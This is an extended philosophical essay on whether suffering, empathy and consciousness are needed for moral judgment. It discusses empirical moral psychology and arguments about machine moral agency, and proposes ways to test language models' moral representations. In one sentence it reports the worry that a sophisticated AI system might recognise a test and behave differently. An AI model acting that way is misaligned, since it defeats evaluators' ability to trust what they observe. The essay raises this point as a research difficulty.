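The main difficulty for Blair's model, raised by the philosopher Shaun Nichols, is that it explains why suffering seems *bad* but not why an act seems *wrong*. A person with toothache may cry, and so may the loser of a fair race, though nobody has wronged either of them. Young children can already tell the difference. Schein and Gray cite evidence that they show more empathy for victims of real wrongs than for "cry-babies".

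Nichols's own model has two inputs, an emotional response to others' distress and a set of rules about which acts are forbidden. The rules identify an act as a violation, and the emotion leads people to judge the violation more serious and less dependent on authority than a breach of etiquette. Nobody condemns a toothache, because it breaks no rule. Chewing gum in class does break a rule, but the violation upsets hardly anyone, so people don't judge it wrong in this stronger way.

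Nichols tested the model with a different emotion, disgust. He asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his water before drinking it. They treated this more like a moral violation than an ordinary lapse of manners, and were less willing to say the host could make it acceptable. Schein and Gray think a similar case, spitting in soup, lacks the authority-independent force of an immoral act, but Nichols's results count against their view.

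Nichols's result counts against the claim that suffering is the core of moral judgment, because it suggests that other strong negative feelings can play the same role. His model also relies heavily on rules without explaining where they come from. A system with enough rules could condemn most ordinary cruelty without representing anyone's pain, but it would fail to condemn new ways of hurting people that no rule covered.

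### The dyadic theory

Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) give suffering a more central role. They argue that the essence of moral judgment is the perception of two minds, an intentional agent and a suffering patient (the one acted upon). People compare acts with this template, and the closer the match, the more immoral the act seems. In the 2018 version of the theory, harm means an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient, abbreviated A→P.

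Schein and Gray illustrate the template with the sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." "Gish" is a nonsense word, but readers immediately think the man did something wrong. *Promiscuous condemnation* reports nine experiments on similar sentences. In the first seven, participants often judged nonsense acts such as "John pelled" to be immoral, especially when the context included intention and suffering. In the other two, time pressure increased condemnation.

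On this theory, the severity of a judgment depends on how capable the agent seems of planning, how capable the patient seems of feeling, and how clearly the agent caused damage to the patient. A company boss who hits a two-year-old matches the template almost perfectly, while a one-year-old who squashes an ant hardly matches it at all. The clerk is somewhere in between, because the patient is obviously vulnerable but the clerk did not create the error on purpose, and her silence is a less visible cause than an act would be. The theory therefore predicts that people will condemn her less than a clerk who falsified the record.

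Schein and Gray also claim that judging an act immoral leads people to see harm in it, which makes it seem more immoral still. They call this the *dyadic loop* and use it to explain why moral disputes become polarised.

Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) objected that "essence" was vague and that the theory seemed to imply that an act could offend people only if they thought it caused suffering. Schein and Gray concede that the early claims went beyond the evidence. In their later version, moral judgments arise from three connected components: a norm violation, negative feeling, and perceived harm. This is more plausible, but it gives suffering a smaller role.

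### Suffering without wrongdoing

The strongest-looking evidence for the theory comes from asking people to name something morally wrong. Schein and Gray report that over 90% gave an example of harm, such as murder or abuse. Piazza, Sousa and colleagues (2018), in *Which appraisals are foundational to moral judgment?*, objected that the original study counted murder, stealing and adultery as harm, although these are also typical injustices.

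To separate the two, Piazza and colleagues asked American adults to describe a real act of wrongdoing they had recently seen or heard about. Participants rated how wrong it was from 1 to 7 and then how well ten descriptions fitted it. The researchers combined "caused someone pain" and "negatively affected the wellbeing of someone" into a measure of harm, and "unjust", "unfair", "selfish" and "dishonest" into a measure of injustice. They used these and three other measures together to predict the wrongness ratings in the 138 usable answers.

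With the other measures held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived injustice went with a rise of 0.48 standard deviations in wrongness, compared with 0.29 for harm. Impurity, disloyalty and disrespect for authority were not significant predictors. The comparison somewhat favours injustice, because calling an act "unjust" comes close to calling it wrong, while saying that it caused pain doesn't. But pain clearly isn't enough on its own for people to judge an act wrong. As Piazza and colleagues point out, many people accept the suffering of a jailed criminal or of an animal in a vaccine trial.

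Kürthy and Sousa (2024) provide causal evidence from an experiment in *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing*. They wrote two versions of each of four stories in which someone knowingly harms another person, and gave each of 888 participants one version. In one story, the owner of a startup lets two employees go. In the milder version, they are his least experienced staff, and the savings will make the company profitable. In the harsher version, they have worked exceptionally hard, the company is already very successful, and he will gain only slightly more profit.

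Nearly all participants (97%) agreed that the main character could foresee the harm, but their verdicts depended heavily on the version. The correlation between version and verdict (0 means no relationship, 1 a perfect one) was as follows.

| Story | What the unjust version added | Correlation with judging the act wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing match | An illegal punch | 0.84 |
| Chess game | An expert tricks a novice into playing | 0.81 |
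| Break-up | No explanation to a considerate boyfriend | 0.63 |
| Dismissal | Hard-working staff, little to gain | 0.29 |

The changes may have affected more than perceived injustice, since someone abandoned without explanation probably suffers more, and an illegal punch also breaks a rule. The results still show that the same kind of harm can seem wrong or acceptable depending on how it happens. Royzman and Borislow (2023) replied that injustice is not a sufficient explanation either, because people sometimes see an injustice without judging it wrong.

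These findings count more against the claim that suffering alone is the core of moral judgment than against the four-capacity view. Piazza and colleagues define injustice, in this context, as causing suffering without considering the balance of interests involved, typically from selfish motives. To notice such injustice, a judge must compare people's interests and recognise when someone has favoured their own, and these abilities belong to two of the other capacities. By recognising suffering, a judge can tell that something is at stake for someone, but the judge needs the other capacities to determine whether anybody acted wrongly.

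### Wrongs that seem to hurt nobody

The opposite problem is that people condemn acts that have no victim. Examples include the flag story from the 1993 study by Haidt and colleagues, and a story about a man who eats his dog after it has died in an accident. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Haidt later challenged people to defend such verdicts. Participants objected that an incestuous brother and sister might have a child with birth defects, although the story said the pair had taken extraordinary precautions. When reminded of this, they kept their verdict and said things like "I don't know why it's wrong, it just is." Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding* and concluded that people mostly find reasons after they have reached a verdict.

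The philosopher Daniel Jacobson replies that the incest case does provide reasons based on harm. Even if all went well, the siblings took an enormous emotional risk, and people may respond to that risk before they can put it into words. Schein and Gray reply more generally that researchers decided these acts were harmless without asking the study participants, who often see substantial harm in them. The cases are also bizarre, which may itself increase condemnation.

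There is good evidence that people see such harm. Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla, in *Anger, disgust and presumption of harm in reaction to taboo breaking behaviours*, found that participants presumed harm to others even when the act was described as harmless and involving nobody else. In *Harm mediates the disgust-immorality link*, accounting for perceived harm often eliminated the relationship between disgust and condemnation.

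But finding that people perceive harm doesn't show that this perception produced their verdict. The dyadic theory itself says that condemnation makes people see harm, so the two should occur together whichever comes first. The evidence about which comes first is conflicting. Schein and Gray think that seeing harm is quick and intuitive, while judging an act harmless takes effort. But participants in Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla's research no longer presumed symbolic harm when given a distracting mental task, which suggests that people infer at least some of the harm after reaching their verdict.

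Better evidence for the theory comes from changing what people believe about victims. Marginal Revolution's *Who is a victim?* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Jake Womick and colleagues on people's assumptions about who is vulnerable. These assumptions predicted moral judgments and charitable behaviour, and changing them experimentally changed moral evaluations. This supports the claim that perceived vulnerability affects moral judgment, though it doesn't show that every moral judgment depends on it.

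Two other findings suggest that some moral judgments do not depend on perceived harm. Rottman and Young (2019) compared violence and maltreatment with violations of purity, such as sacrilege. People judged harmful acts much more severely when they were larger or more frequent, but size and frequency made relatively little difference to judgments about purity. If perceived harm were behind both kinds of judgment, we would expect people to judge sacrilege more severely when there is more of it, as they do with violence. This is a serious difference for a functional account, because the two kinds of judgment respond differently to the same change in input.

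Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) distinguished distress at seeing people hurt from reluctance to perform certain actions, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a fake stage knife. In four experiments, this reluctance predicted condemnation in moral dilemmas better than the response to victims' suffering did. In a fifth, they varied how unpleasant the action was to perform and how much suffering it was expected to cause, and each had a large, independent effect on moral judgment.

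Broken promises to the dead raise a different problem. In one of the 1993 stories, a son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, then doesn't because he is busy. In some cultures there is an obvious victim. Schein and Gray describe a Brahman belief that an eldest son who eats chicken after his father's funeral condemns his father's soul to suffering. But a person who thinks the mother no longer exists can still believe the son wronged her. A defender could say that the broken promise frustrates something she wanted, which is bad for her even though she will never feel it. This keeps the idea of a victim but replaces suffering with a broader notion of interests.

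Even that broader notion has trouble with some kinds of unfairness. Suppose the clerk's manager has an unexpected £100 to give away and two equally deserving clerks. He gives it all to the one he likes, and the other never finds out. She is no worse off than if the money had never existed. To say that he harmed her by giving her less than her fair share, we must first know what is fair, so the perception of harm cannot explain the judgment of unfairness.

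Suffering is probably central to a large and important class of moral judgments, without being what makes every moral judgment moral. A defender of the four capacities can limit the account, as with the flag case, or widen the first capacity to cover interests of any kind. Widening it handles the case of the dead mother better, but leaves judgments about sacrilege unexplained.

### Testing the steps in language models

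A model that predicts text well has to detect signs of distress, since they affect what people in the text say next. It is harder to establish whether such a model represents someone as badly off and whether this affects its moral verdicts. The raffle phrases in the 14-model study are at most indirect evidence, because losing a raffle barely counts as suffering and the study did not isolate a representation of a victim's pain.

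In a direct test, researchers would look for an internal pattern that distinguishes descriptions of a patient in agony from descriptions of a comfortable one, across many wordings. They would then suppress the pattern and ask the model about the clerk's silence. If the model condemned her less but still condemned a colleague who cheated at cards, that would be evidence that the representation of pain had contributed to the verdict. They would also need to check that the model could still process the facts of the case, because a model that no longer represented the patient at all might give the same answer.

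Behavioural tests could use newly invented verbs in place of "gish", so that the model could not rely on the moral connotations of familiar verbs. Kürthy and Sousa's paired stories would test whether its verdicts respond to more than the amount of harm. Researchers would also need to test the torturer's case. A model writing an interrogator's lines may use a detailed representation of the victim's pain to make the threats more effective, so they would need to find out whether the same representation counts *against* hurting someone when the model gives its own verdict.

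## Whether suffering must be felt to be understood

A language model might do well on every one of those tests without having felt anything. Some philosophers would say that such a model doesn't understand what is bad about agony, so its verdict on the clerk is hollow. Two demands can lie behind this worry. The first is that a judge must be conscious, and specifically sentient, so that it knows from experience what it is for something to hurt. The second is that a judge must have affective empathy, which means coming to feel something like what another person feels. Someone who feels her own toothache but feels nothing when other people suffer meets the first demand but not the second.

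The two demands also require different evidence. Psychologists can investigate the second by studying people who share others' feelings less than most, or who have lost some of their emotional responses after brain damage. Nobody has examined a judge known to lack consciousness, so the argument about the first demand relies mostly on imaginary cases.

### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that duplicates a human being exactly, molecule for molecule, but has no conscious experience. It winces, cries at sad films and complains about the weather, and feels nothing. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It could certainly do good and harm, but a hurricane can do harm too. Véliz concludes that it couldn't be an agent, and she extends the conclusion to algorithms, which duplicate some human functions and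 show no good evidence of feeling. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. A moral agent responds to moral reasons as reasons.
2. To respond in this way to the fact that an act hurts someone, an agent must understand what hurting is.
3. Only a being that has experienced pain understands what hurting is.
4. Zombies and algorithms have never experienced pain.
5. So zombies and algorithms are not moral agents.

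The argument depends mostly on its third step. Véliz imagines a woman asking a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. Similarly, a robot might offer to carry someone's heavy shopping, but it would be following an instruction, with no idea what aching arms feel like. A system without feelings could have a list of "values", each with a number for its importance, but on Véliz's view it could not value anything. She thinks a general sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough, however, so a person who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour.

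Other philosophers apply the consciousness requirement to different parts of moral thought. Kenneth Himma holds that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. Raffaele Rodogno argues that nobody can fully grasp the concept *morally wrong* without mastering when certain emotions are appropriate. He compares someone who lacks this mastery to a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequency of anything she touches. She could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but she couldn't grasp why a colour makes people feel calm or happy, because that connection depends on how the colour looks.

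Some of Véliz's contrasts between people and algorithms are out of date. She was thinking of chess programs, targeted advertising and self-driving cars when she wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, but language models often change their answers in response to an argument. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that the leading models can identify the morally relevant features of a new case and govern their behaviour by long documents of principles. These abilities don't undermine her argument from experience, because a zombie could, by definition, have all of them.

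Véliz is writing about moral agency, which requires more than moral judgment. Someone who hears from a trusted friend that a farming practice is cruel can sincerely judge it wrong before understanding much about it. So even if Véliz is right about agency, an unfeeling machine might make moral judgments that it understood poorly. Véliz would probably deny this too. She says that psychopaths know and can report what others consider right and wrong but have no moral conviction of their own, and she would presumably say the same of the machine.

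### Four capacities without consciousness

Semler (2025) gives the most detailed reply in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. She imagines a team trying to build a robot that is a moral agent. The team can give the robot any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. The robot would still have access consciousness, which means that information in one part of the system is available for memory and reasoning elsewhere. Semler argues that the robot could have each of four capacities that moral agency seems to need.

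The first is *action*. On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler argues that these states need not feel like anything. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, though the belief can lead someone to pack her passport. Wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard need not involve a feeling either. If satisfying a desire *causes* pleasure, the pleasure is separate from the desire, which counts against theories that define desire in terms of pleasure.

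All of Semler's examples here involve people who are conscious most of the time. An opponent could say that the belief about Switzerland counts as a belief only because the person who holds it can bring it to mind and consciously endorse it. But Semler can reply that the most popular theories of belief don't require this. They define belief by internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal role.

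The second capacity is having *moral concepts*. For Semler, having a concept means being able to use it accurately and appropriately, and she thinks the standard may be demanding. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Concepts like equality do not seem to involve any particular feeling, so the difficult case is pain. Semler distinguishes the first-person concept of pain, which includes what pain feels like, from the third-person concept, which we use when somebody else is in pain. The robot would lack the first-person concept, but it could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

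The clerk also relies mainly on the third-person concept. She needs to know that the patient in bed 12 is in severe pain and that her report would relieve it. She doesn't need to know exactly what his pain is like, and she couldn't find out anyway.

Semler replies to Rodogno with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact, including those about colour vision, but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether she learns anything new when she first sees red. Semler points out that both sides seem to assume that Mary already has the *concept* of red. Rodogno's blind woman likewise has the concept of blue, and she can learn that blue calms people and study the neural mechanism behind this effect.

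The example shows that someone can have a concept without the experience, but it helps Semler less with pain. Suppose another Mary has never felt anything unpleasant but has learned everything books can teach about pain. She has the concept of pain, but much of what makes pain matter morally seems to be how it feels, so she could be missing what makes pain a moral reason. Semler includes "causing pain is bad" among the facts the robot would know. The robot could have learned this from people, or inferred it from how hard animals try to avoid pain. It is less clear that either source would let it see *why* pain is bad.

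Semler divides the third capacity, *responsiveness to moral reasons*, into three parts. In her example, Aleks can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would injure nobody. He must notice that the short route would injure someone, count this as a reason against taking it, and be able to change his decision because of it. None of this seems to require feeling. A robot could learn about the injury from a description, or identify pain from its known signs in the brain.

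Véliz objects that an agent must *feel* the pull of a reason. Semler agrees that feelings often help people make moral decisions quickly and accurately. But if we learned that a woman had made a long series of careful moral decisions without any influence from her feelings, we wouldn't conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons. Feelings can also mislead people, especially when their own interests are at stake. This is probably Semler's strongest argument, because responsiveness to reasons depends largely on what would change a decision, and a feeling is only one of the things that could change it.

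Véliz also doubts that a machine could respond to moral reasons by following a set of instructions. A programmer might tell a robot never to make people cry, as a proxy for not causing suffering, but the robot would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but another unforeseen case would soon cause the same problem. This is a good objection to rulebooks, but Semler replies to similar arguments that the problem lies in the programming rather than in the absence of consciousness, since an agent without feelings need not follow a rulebook.

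Véliz follows Hume in thinking that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act morally, and concludes that a being without feelings would have no moral motivation. Semler replies that a robot without feelings could still desire that other people be well off, because desires need not involve feelings. It might even have more desires about others than about itself, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying desires about itself.

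### A kernel of experience

The fourth capacity is *moral understanding*. Someone could assign the right weight to every reason by following a manual, without understanding why those reasons matter. Semler describes what is missing using a list of six abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, including following another person's explanation of why something is wrong, explaining it in one's own words, and reaching the right conclusion about a similar case. Semler argues that these are reasoning abilities and that none requires consciousness.

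She then tries to weaken the intuition that understanding depends on having felt something. Mel has been sad, but this doesn't mean she understands depression, and a depressed friend could fairly criticise her for suggesting it did. A person who has never been a refugee can understand that being one is morally significant. We have no idea what suffering is like for an octopus, but we can understand why it might be wrong to hurt one.

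As Semler acknowledges, everyone in these examples is conscious. The examples show that understanding doesn't require having the same experience as the victim, which Véliz already accepts. Véliz requires only what Semler calls a "kernel" of experience, some acquaintance with pleasure and pain that a judge can extend to unfamiliar cases. On this view, we understand that hurting an octopus is wrong partly because we know what pain feels like.

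Semler replies that a defender of the kernel view must explain why knowing that pain is bad, without having felt it, is not enough to understand wrongness, and why a little experience of pain should help someone understand morality more broadly. The second is a good challenge, because it is hard to see how stubbing a toe could enable someone to understand exile or betrayal.

The first is easier to answer. A defender can say that the badness of pain consists largely in how it feels. On that view, a being that has never felt anything bad knows that pain is bad in the way that someone with no sense of taste knows that a wine is good. She can rely on the critics, and with enough chemistry she might predict their verdicts on new wines, but she still doesn't understand what they are talking about. Semler could respond that wine is a poor comparison, because the moral judge can explain its verdicts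 in terms of what victims want and how their lives go. The two sides would then disagree about whether those explanations leave anything more to understand, and neither has an argument that should convince the other.

Semler also admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that such a being is possible is, as she says, partly speculative.

### Who bears the burden of proof

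Semler concludes that the robot would be a moral agent or, on a weaker reading, that she has shifted the burden of proof. Anyone who still thinks consciousness is necessary must then either explain why the robot does not properly have the four capacities, or name another capacity that moral agency needs and that requires consciousness.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar similarly argue that Rawls's "sense of justice" does not require sentience. A person with this sense can understand the principles of justice, apply them, and act from an effective desire to follow them. Understanding is a modest requirement, because Rawls expects all citizens to acquire it through their education. Applying the principles means, for instance, working out whether a proposed policy would violate some group's basic liberties. Neither understanding the principles nor applying them obviously involves a feeling. Acting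 *from* them is the difficult part, which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar interpret as reliability across circumstances.

One possible objection is that no one could tell whether a machine was acting from the principles or merely in accordance with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply, following Kant, that people cannot be certain of their own motives either, so it would be unfair to demand proof from machines. They think machines may even be easier to test. Researchers could place the same system in the majority in one simulated democratic decision and in the minority in another, and check whether it still followed the principles when they no longer served its interests. They note that a sophisticated system might recognise the test and behave differently, which is a serious practical difficulty. They conclude that the sceptic must explain why the capacity to act from the principles should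 matter less in a being that is not sentient.

However, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's argument is about political standing. Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens could share despite disagreeing about the nature of the mind, so it must not depend on any contested theory. Some philosophers think that wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure if it seems to happen, while others think it means being disposed to bring it about. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that Rawls's conception can't depend on either view. That may be a good reason not to make sentience a condition of citizenship, but it doesn't settle which theory of desire is true. Anyone who gives desire a role in a theory of moral judgment will eventually have to answer that question.

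Shifting the burden gives some support to the claim that a being without consciousness could have the four capacities, because it shows that a common reason for ruling this out is incomplete. It gives much less support to the claim that a particular machine makes moral judgments in the same sense as the clerk. Someone who makes that claim must show that the machine has everything the role requires, and a possibility that nobody has refuted is not evidence that it does.

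The zombie case can't settle the question either, because the verdict people reach depends on whether they already accept functionalism. Semler describes a zombie that has hurt somebody, explains why this was wrong and offers the victim compensation, and she sees no clear reason to deny that it is responsible. Véliz considers a very similar creature and finds it incoherent as a moral agent. A functionalist will say that a zombie makes moral judgments, since it has every state with the right role. Someone who thinks that feeling is part of moral judgment will say that it doesn't, and that functionalism is wrong because it implies that it does.

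### Sentimentalism as a rival account

Moral sentimentalists think that emotions and desires play the leading role in morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates four versions of the view, which are logically independent of one another. Applied to the clerk, they are:

- **Explanatory:** our feelings about her silence explain why we think it wrong.
- **Judgment:** thinking it wrong consists at least partly in having such a response, or is a thought about such responses.
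- **Metaphysical:** the fact that it is wrong involves our responses, perhaps as the fact that rotten food is disgusting does.
- **Epistemological:** our justification for thinking it wrong ultimately rests on responses of a certain kind.

Only the second version says what a moral judgment *is*, so it is the most direct rival to a functional account. But the two conflict only if the responses must be conscious feelings. The encyclopedia uses "sentiment" broadly, to cover emotions, desires, plans and dispositions. A functionalist can agree that moral judgment is partly a desire or a plan, and define either by its role. Rodogno and Véliz are more serious opponents because they insist that feeling is necessary.

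The explanatory version dates back at least to the eighteenth century, when Francis Hutcheson proposed that people have an innate moral sense, which approves above all of a calm desire for the happiness of others. In a modern theory that is similar in some ways, Haidt holds that quick flashes of emotion cause most moral judgments, and compares these flashes to a constantly moving gauge of liking and disliking. One objection in the encyclopedia is that he does not distinguish moral from non-moral evaluations, which is the specification problem again. His theory is also about human beings, and a different sort of judge might reach the same kind of state in another way.

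Hume thought that moral approval is, or at least comes from, a special kind of pleasure. We feel it when we consider someone's character in general, without regard to our own interests, because we share in the happiness that such a character tends to bring to others. But Hume noticed that we can approve of someone without this shared pleasure. If illness prevents a generous woman from helping anybody, there are no happy beneficiaries for us to sympathise with, but we think no less of her character. He explained this by saying that we correct our first responses. This makes his theory more accurate, but it also reduces the role of feeling in it. If correction can keep our approval steady while the feeling varies, it is harder to maintain that the approval simply is the feeling.

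In Michael Slote's more recent version, moral approval is the warmth that an empathic person feels towards someone who acts out of empathy. This seems to imply that people with very little affective empathy should have trouble making moral judgments at all. Researchers can investigate this, unlike claims about zombies.

### Psychopathy

People with psychopathy are the standard example of cognitive empathy without much affective empathy. They can work out what others think and feel, but they seem to share little of the feeling. If affective empathy is necessary for moral judgment, their moral judgments should be absent or badly distorted.

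Blair's 1995 results on the moral/conventional task seemed to show that psychopaths' moral judgments were distorted. But his sample, which *Psychopaths and blame* describes as small, consisted of ten psychopaths and ten other patients in secure psychiatric hospitals. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* notes that the people Blair studied were legally classified as having Psychopathic Disorder, which may not match a modern research diagnosis.

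Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl later studied 109 imprisoned offenders. They made participants choose whether each act was a moral or a conventional wrong, so that nobody could make a good impression by condemning everything. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) report that Aharoni's team found no relationship between total psychopathy score and performance, though some components of psychopathy, along with other variables, did help to explain performance. This is better evidence than Blair's because the sample was larger and participants had less incentive to answer strategically.

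It is still evidence about what the offenders *know*, since a man could sort the acts correctly by remembering what most people think, without condemning the acts himself. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study in the United States that tried to separate personal judgment from knowledge of social standards. Some participants said whether they personally found the actions in a set of moral dilemmas acceptable, and others said whether society would. If people high in psychopathy differed only in their understanding of social standards, psychopathy should have been related to both sets of answers in the same way. The results suggested that these people differ in both their understanding and their personal standards.

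A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld found only weak associations overall between psychopathy and people's answers to moral dilemmas or tests of moral reasoning. But several studies have found larger differences in particular kinds of case, which an average can hide.

Young and colleagues compared 20 psychopathic offenders with 25 others, using stories that varied what a person intended and what resulted. The two groups differed over accidental harms, which the psychopathic offenders judged more permissible. This would make sense if they give less weight to suffering. When someone intends harm, the intention also counts against the act, but in an accident there may be little to object to besides what happened to the victim. The psychopathic offenders were not obviously mistaken, however, since many people think a blameless accident is not wrong at all.

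*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* similarly reports, across three studies, that people with more psychopathic traits differed from others when judging acts that cause fear, but hardly at all when judging acts that cause physical harm. The researchers suggest that standard dilemmas miss this difference because they test abstract principles and don't isolate judgments about causing distress. On this interpretation, people can answer many moral questions by reasoning from what they know, but such reasoning helps less in judging how bad it is to frighten someone.

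In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013), Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues asked 102 students whether it would be acceptable to sacrifice someone for a greater good and whether they would do it themselves. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to call it acceptable. This fits the view that emotion matters more for what people do than for what they judge, though hypothetical choices by students are weak evidence about psychopathic offenders or real conduct.

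These studies suggest that affective empathy influences how much weight people give to some kinds of suffering, but they do not support the claim that moral judgment disappears when affective empathy is low. Even the role of affective empathy is uncertain, because psychopathy affects more than one capacity. Semler cites work on psychopaths' wide-ranging problems with rational self-governance, which could also affect their responses to reasons. Brain imaging has not yet identified what is responsible for the differences in their moral judgment. *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* combines results from only a few imaging experiments, and the researchers call their findings preliminary.

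Véliz offers another explanation, which is that psychopaths may be less sentient than other people. She cites evidence that those who tolerate more pain also tend to be more callous. If psychopaths are less sentient, the first demand might explain some of the results as well as the second. But psychopaths do feel pain, and Véliz says that a general sense of it is enough, so she needs a further requirement to exclude them. She suggests that agency might require a minimum level of sensitivity, or moral emotions such as guilt and compassion.

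### Autism and two readings of empathy

Jeanette Kennett argues that moral agency does not require empathy. She holds that autistic people lack empathy but can still deliberate about moral questions and make moral judgments. Elisa Aaltola also draws on autism, but concludes that moral agency requires affective empathy. In her view, autistic people often have low cognitive empathy and high affective empathy, while psychopaths have the reverse, and it is psychopaths who have the moral problems.

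Kennett and Aaltola disagree about the facts of autism as well as the philosophy. If Aaltola is right about autistic people, they are not examples of moral judgment without affective empathy, and Kennett's argument loses its main support. Autistic people also differ a great deal from one another, so it is hard to defend a general claim that they lack either kind of empathy.

Aaltola's own conclusion is too strong, though. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, either by choice or because they lack the motivation to do better. If they are not moral agents, their other impairments could be the reason. She adds that cognitive empathy can supply all the relevant information about how other people feel, so it isn't clear what an agent would lose by not sharing the feeling. This reply is more convincing about judgment than about conduct. A clerk might represent the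 patient's pain perfectly and judge that she ought to report the error, and still find it easier to stay silent because the pain does not trouble her.

Aaltola's description of autism also creates a puzzle for anyone who thinks cognitive empathy is the important kind, because many autistic people have low cognitive empathy but their moral judgments are often unimpaired. One answer is that they have trouble detecting suffering, which is the first step in representing it, but not with the later steps. Semler mentions someone who knows that causing pain is a reason against an act but struggles to read facial expressions. He might not notice that a colleague is upset, but once she tells him, he can represent her as badly off and treat this as a reason to help. A functional account should therefore not tie the capacity to represent suffering to a particular source of information, such as faces.

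### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the lower middle of the front of the brain, helps connect decisions with emotion. In 2003 the philosopher Adina Roskies argued that people who suffer damage to it as adults can still make moral judgments but are often not motivated by them. She was mainly arguing against motivational internalism, the view that sincere moral judgments necessarily bring some motivation, but the cases are also relevant to what emotion contributes to the judgments themselves.

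The best-known patient is EVR, who was in his thirties when surgeons removed a brain tumour that had damaged this region. Afterwards he made a series of disastrous decisions in business and in his personal life. But when researchers tested his social and moral reasoning, using measures that included Kohlberg's dilemmas, he did at least as well as other people. Patients with similar damage tend to sweat less in response to emotionally charged pictures, which suggests that they lack a normal bodily reaction. So EVR seems to have kept his ability to reason about right and wrong after losing much of the emotion that usually accompanies it. An opponent could object that the tests were about invented people, so his good answers don't show what he thought of his own behaviour at the time.

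In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues found a more specific change in such patients' verdicts. They gave moral dilemmas to six people with this damage, healthy people, and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. The six were more willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several, but their answers were otherwise largely normal, including in cases where nearly everyone agrees. As with psychopathy, only some kinds of judgment differed, but here the researchers could compare people with damage to a known region.

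The age at which damage occurs seems to matter too. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Unlike EVR, they reasoned poorly about moral dilemmas, at the level that Kohlberg's theory assigns to young children. This contrast suggests that emotion could be more important for acquiring moral concepts than for continuing to use them, though there were only two patients and early damage may impair learning in many ways.

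If that is right, a machine without feelings would need another way to acquire these concepts. Semler suggests it could learn them from examples or explicit definitions. Human writing contains plenty of both, but the people who wrote it presumably learned their moral concepts partly through feeling. Even if a machine learned to make moral judgments from their writing, this would not show that beings without feelings could have developed moral judgment on their own.

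## Reasoning from other people's perspectives

The patient's pain gives the clerk a reason to report the error, whether or not she feels anything about it. She and her colleague each have a reason to want it unreported. To reach a verdict that takes account of all three people, she has to look at the same act from the patient's and her colleague's positions as well as her own.

"Perspective-taking" is used loosely for at least three operations. *Predicting* means working out what someone believes or wants, as when the clerk guesses that her colleague hopes nobody will check last month's records. *Imagining* means considering the situation with that person's information, fears and priorities. *Weighing* means taking what matters to that person into account in one's own judgment.

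A confidence trickster who telephones a widow about her savings predicts that she will trust a caller who knows the name of her bank. He imagines how frightened she will be when he tells her the account is under attack, so that he can offer help at the right moment. But he gives her loss no weight when deciding whether to go ahead. He could easily work out what a character in a story wrongly believes, so testing a system for that ability would miss the operation that matters most for moral judgment, which is counting another person's loss as a reason against a plan.

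Weighing can also happen without much imagining. Someone who pays to cure blindness in a country she has never visited may know very little about the recipients' lives. Poor imagining can distort the weighing. If the clerk has a high tolerance for pain and pictures *herself* in bed 12, she may conclude that the patient can wait. She needs to imagine being him, with his tolerance. Neither weighing nor imagining requires affective empathy, although feeling some of his distress might keep her from making that mistake.

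### Taking each position in turn

Philosophers have proposed several procedures for weighing perspectives fairly. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith suggested that we judge our own conduct by imagining how it would look to an impartial spectator, someone who knows the facts and has no stake in them. The clerk would first imagine that someone else was keeping quiet. She would then consider what each of the three people feels and why, and ask which of those feelings the spectator could share. He could sympathise with her disappointment over the bonus, but presumably not with her leaving a man in pain to avoid it, so he would disapprove of her silence.

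The procedure is easy to use but hard to check because it involves no arithmetic. The clerk bases the spectator's reactions on her own sense of what is reasonable. If everyone she knows thinks that clerks should protect one another, she may imagine a spectator who thinks so too.

R. M. Hare's procedure relies on universalisability, which he thought was part of the meaning of "ought". In outline, it has four steps:

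1. State the judgment in universal terms, such as "anyone in exactly this situation may stay silent".
2. Imagine being in each person's position, with that person's preferences.
3. Ask whether you can still accept the judgment, knowing that it would apply to you in every one of those positions.
4. If the preferences conflict, treat them all as your own and follow the stronger total.

If we read the welfare figures from the clerk's case as strengths of preference, the clerk has a preference of 10 against reporting, her colleague has one of 5 against it, and the patient has one of 40 for it. The balance is 25 in favour of reporting.

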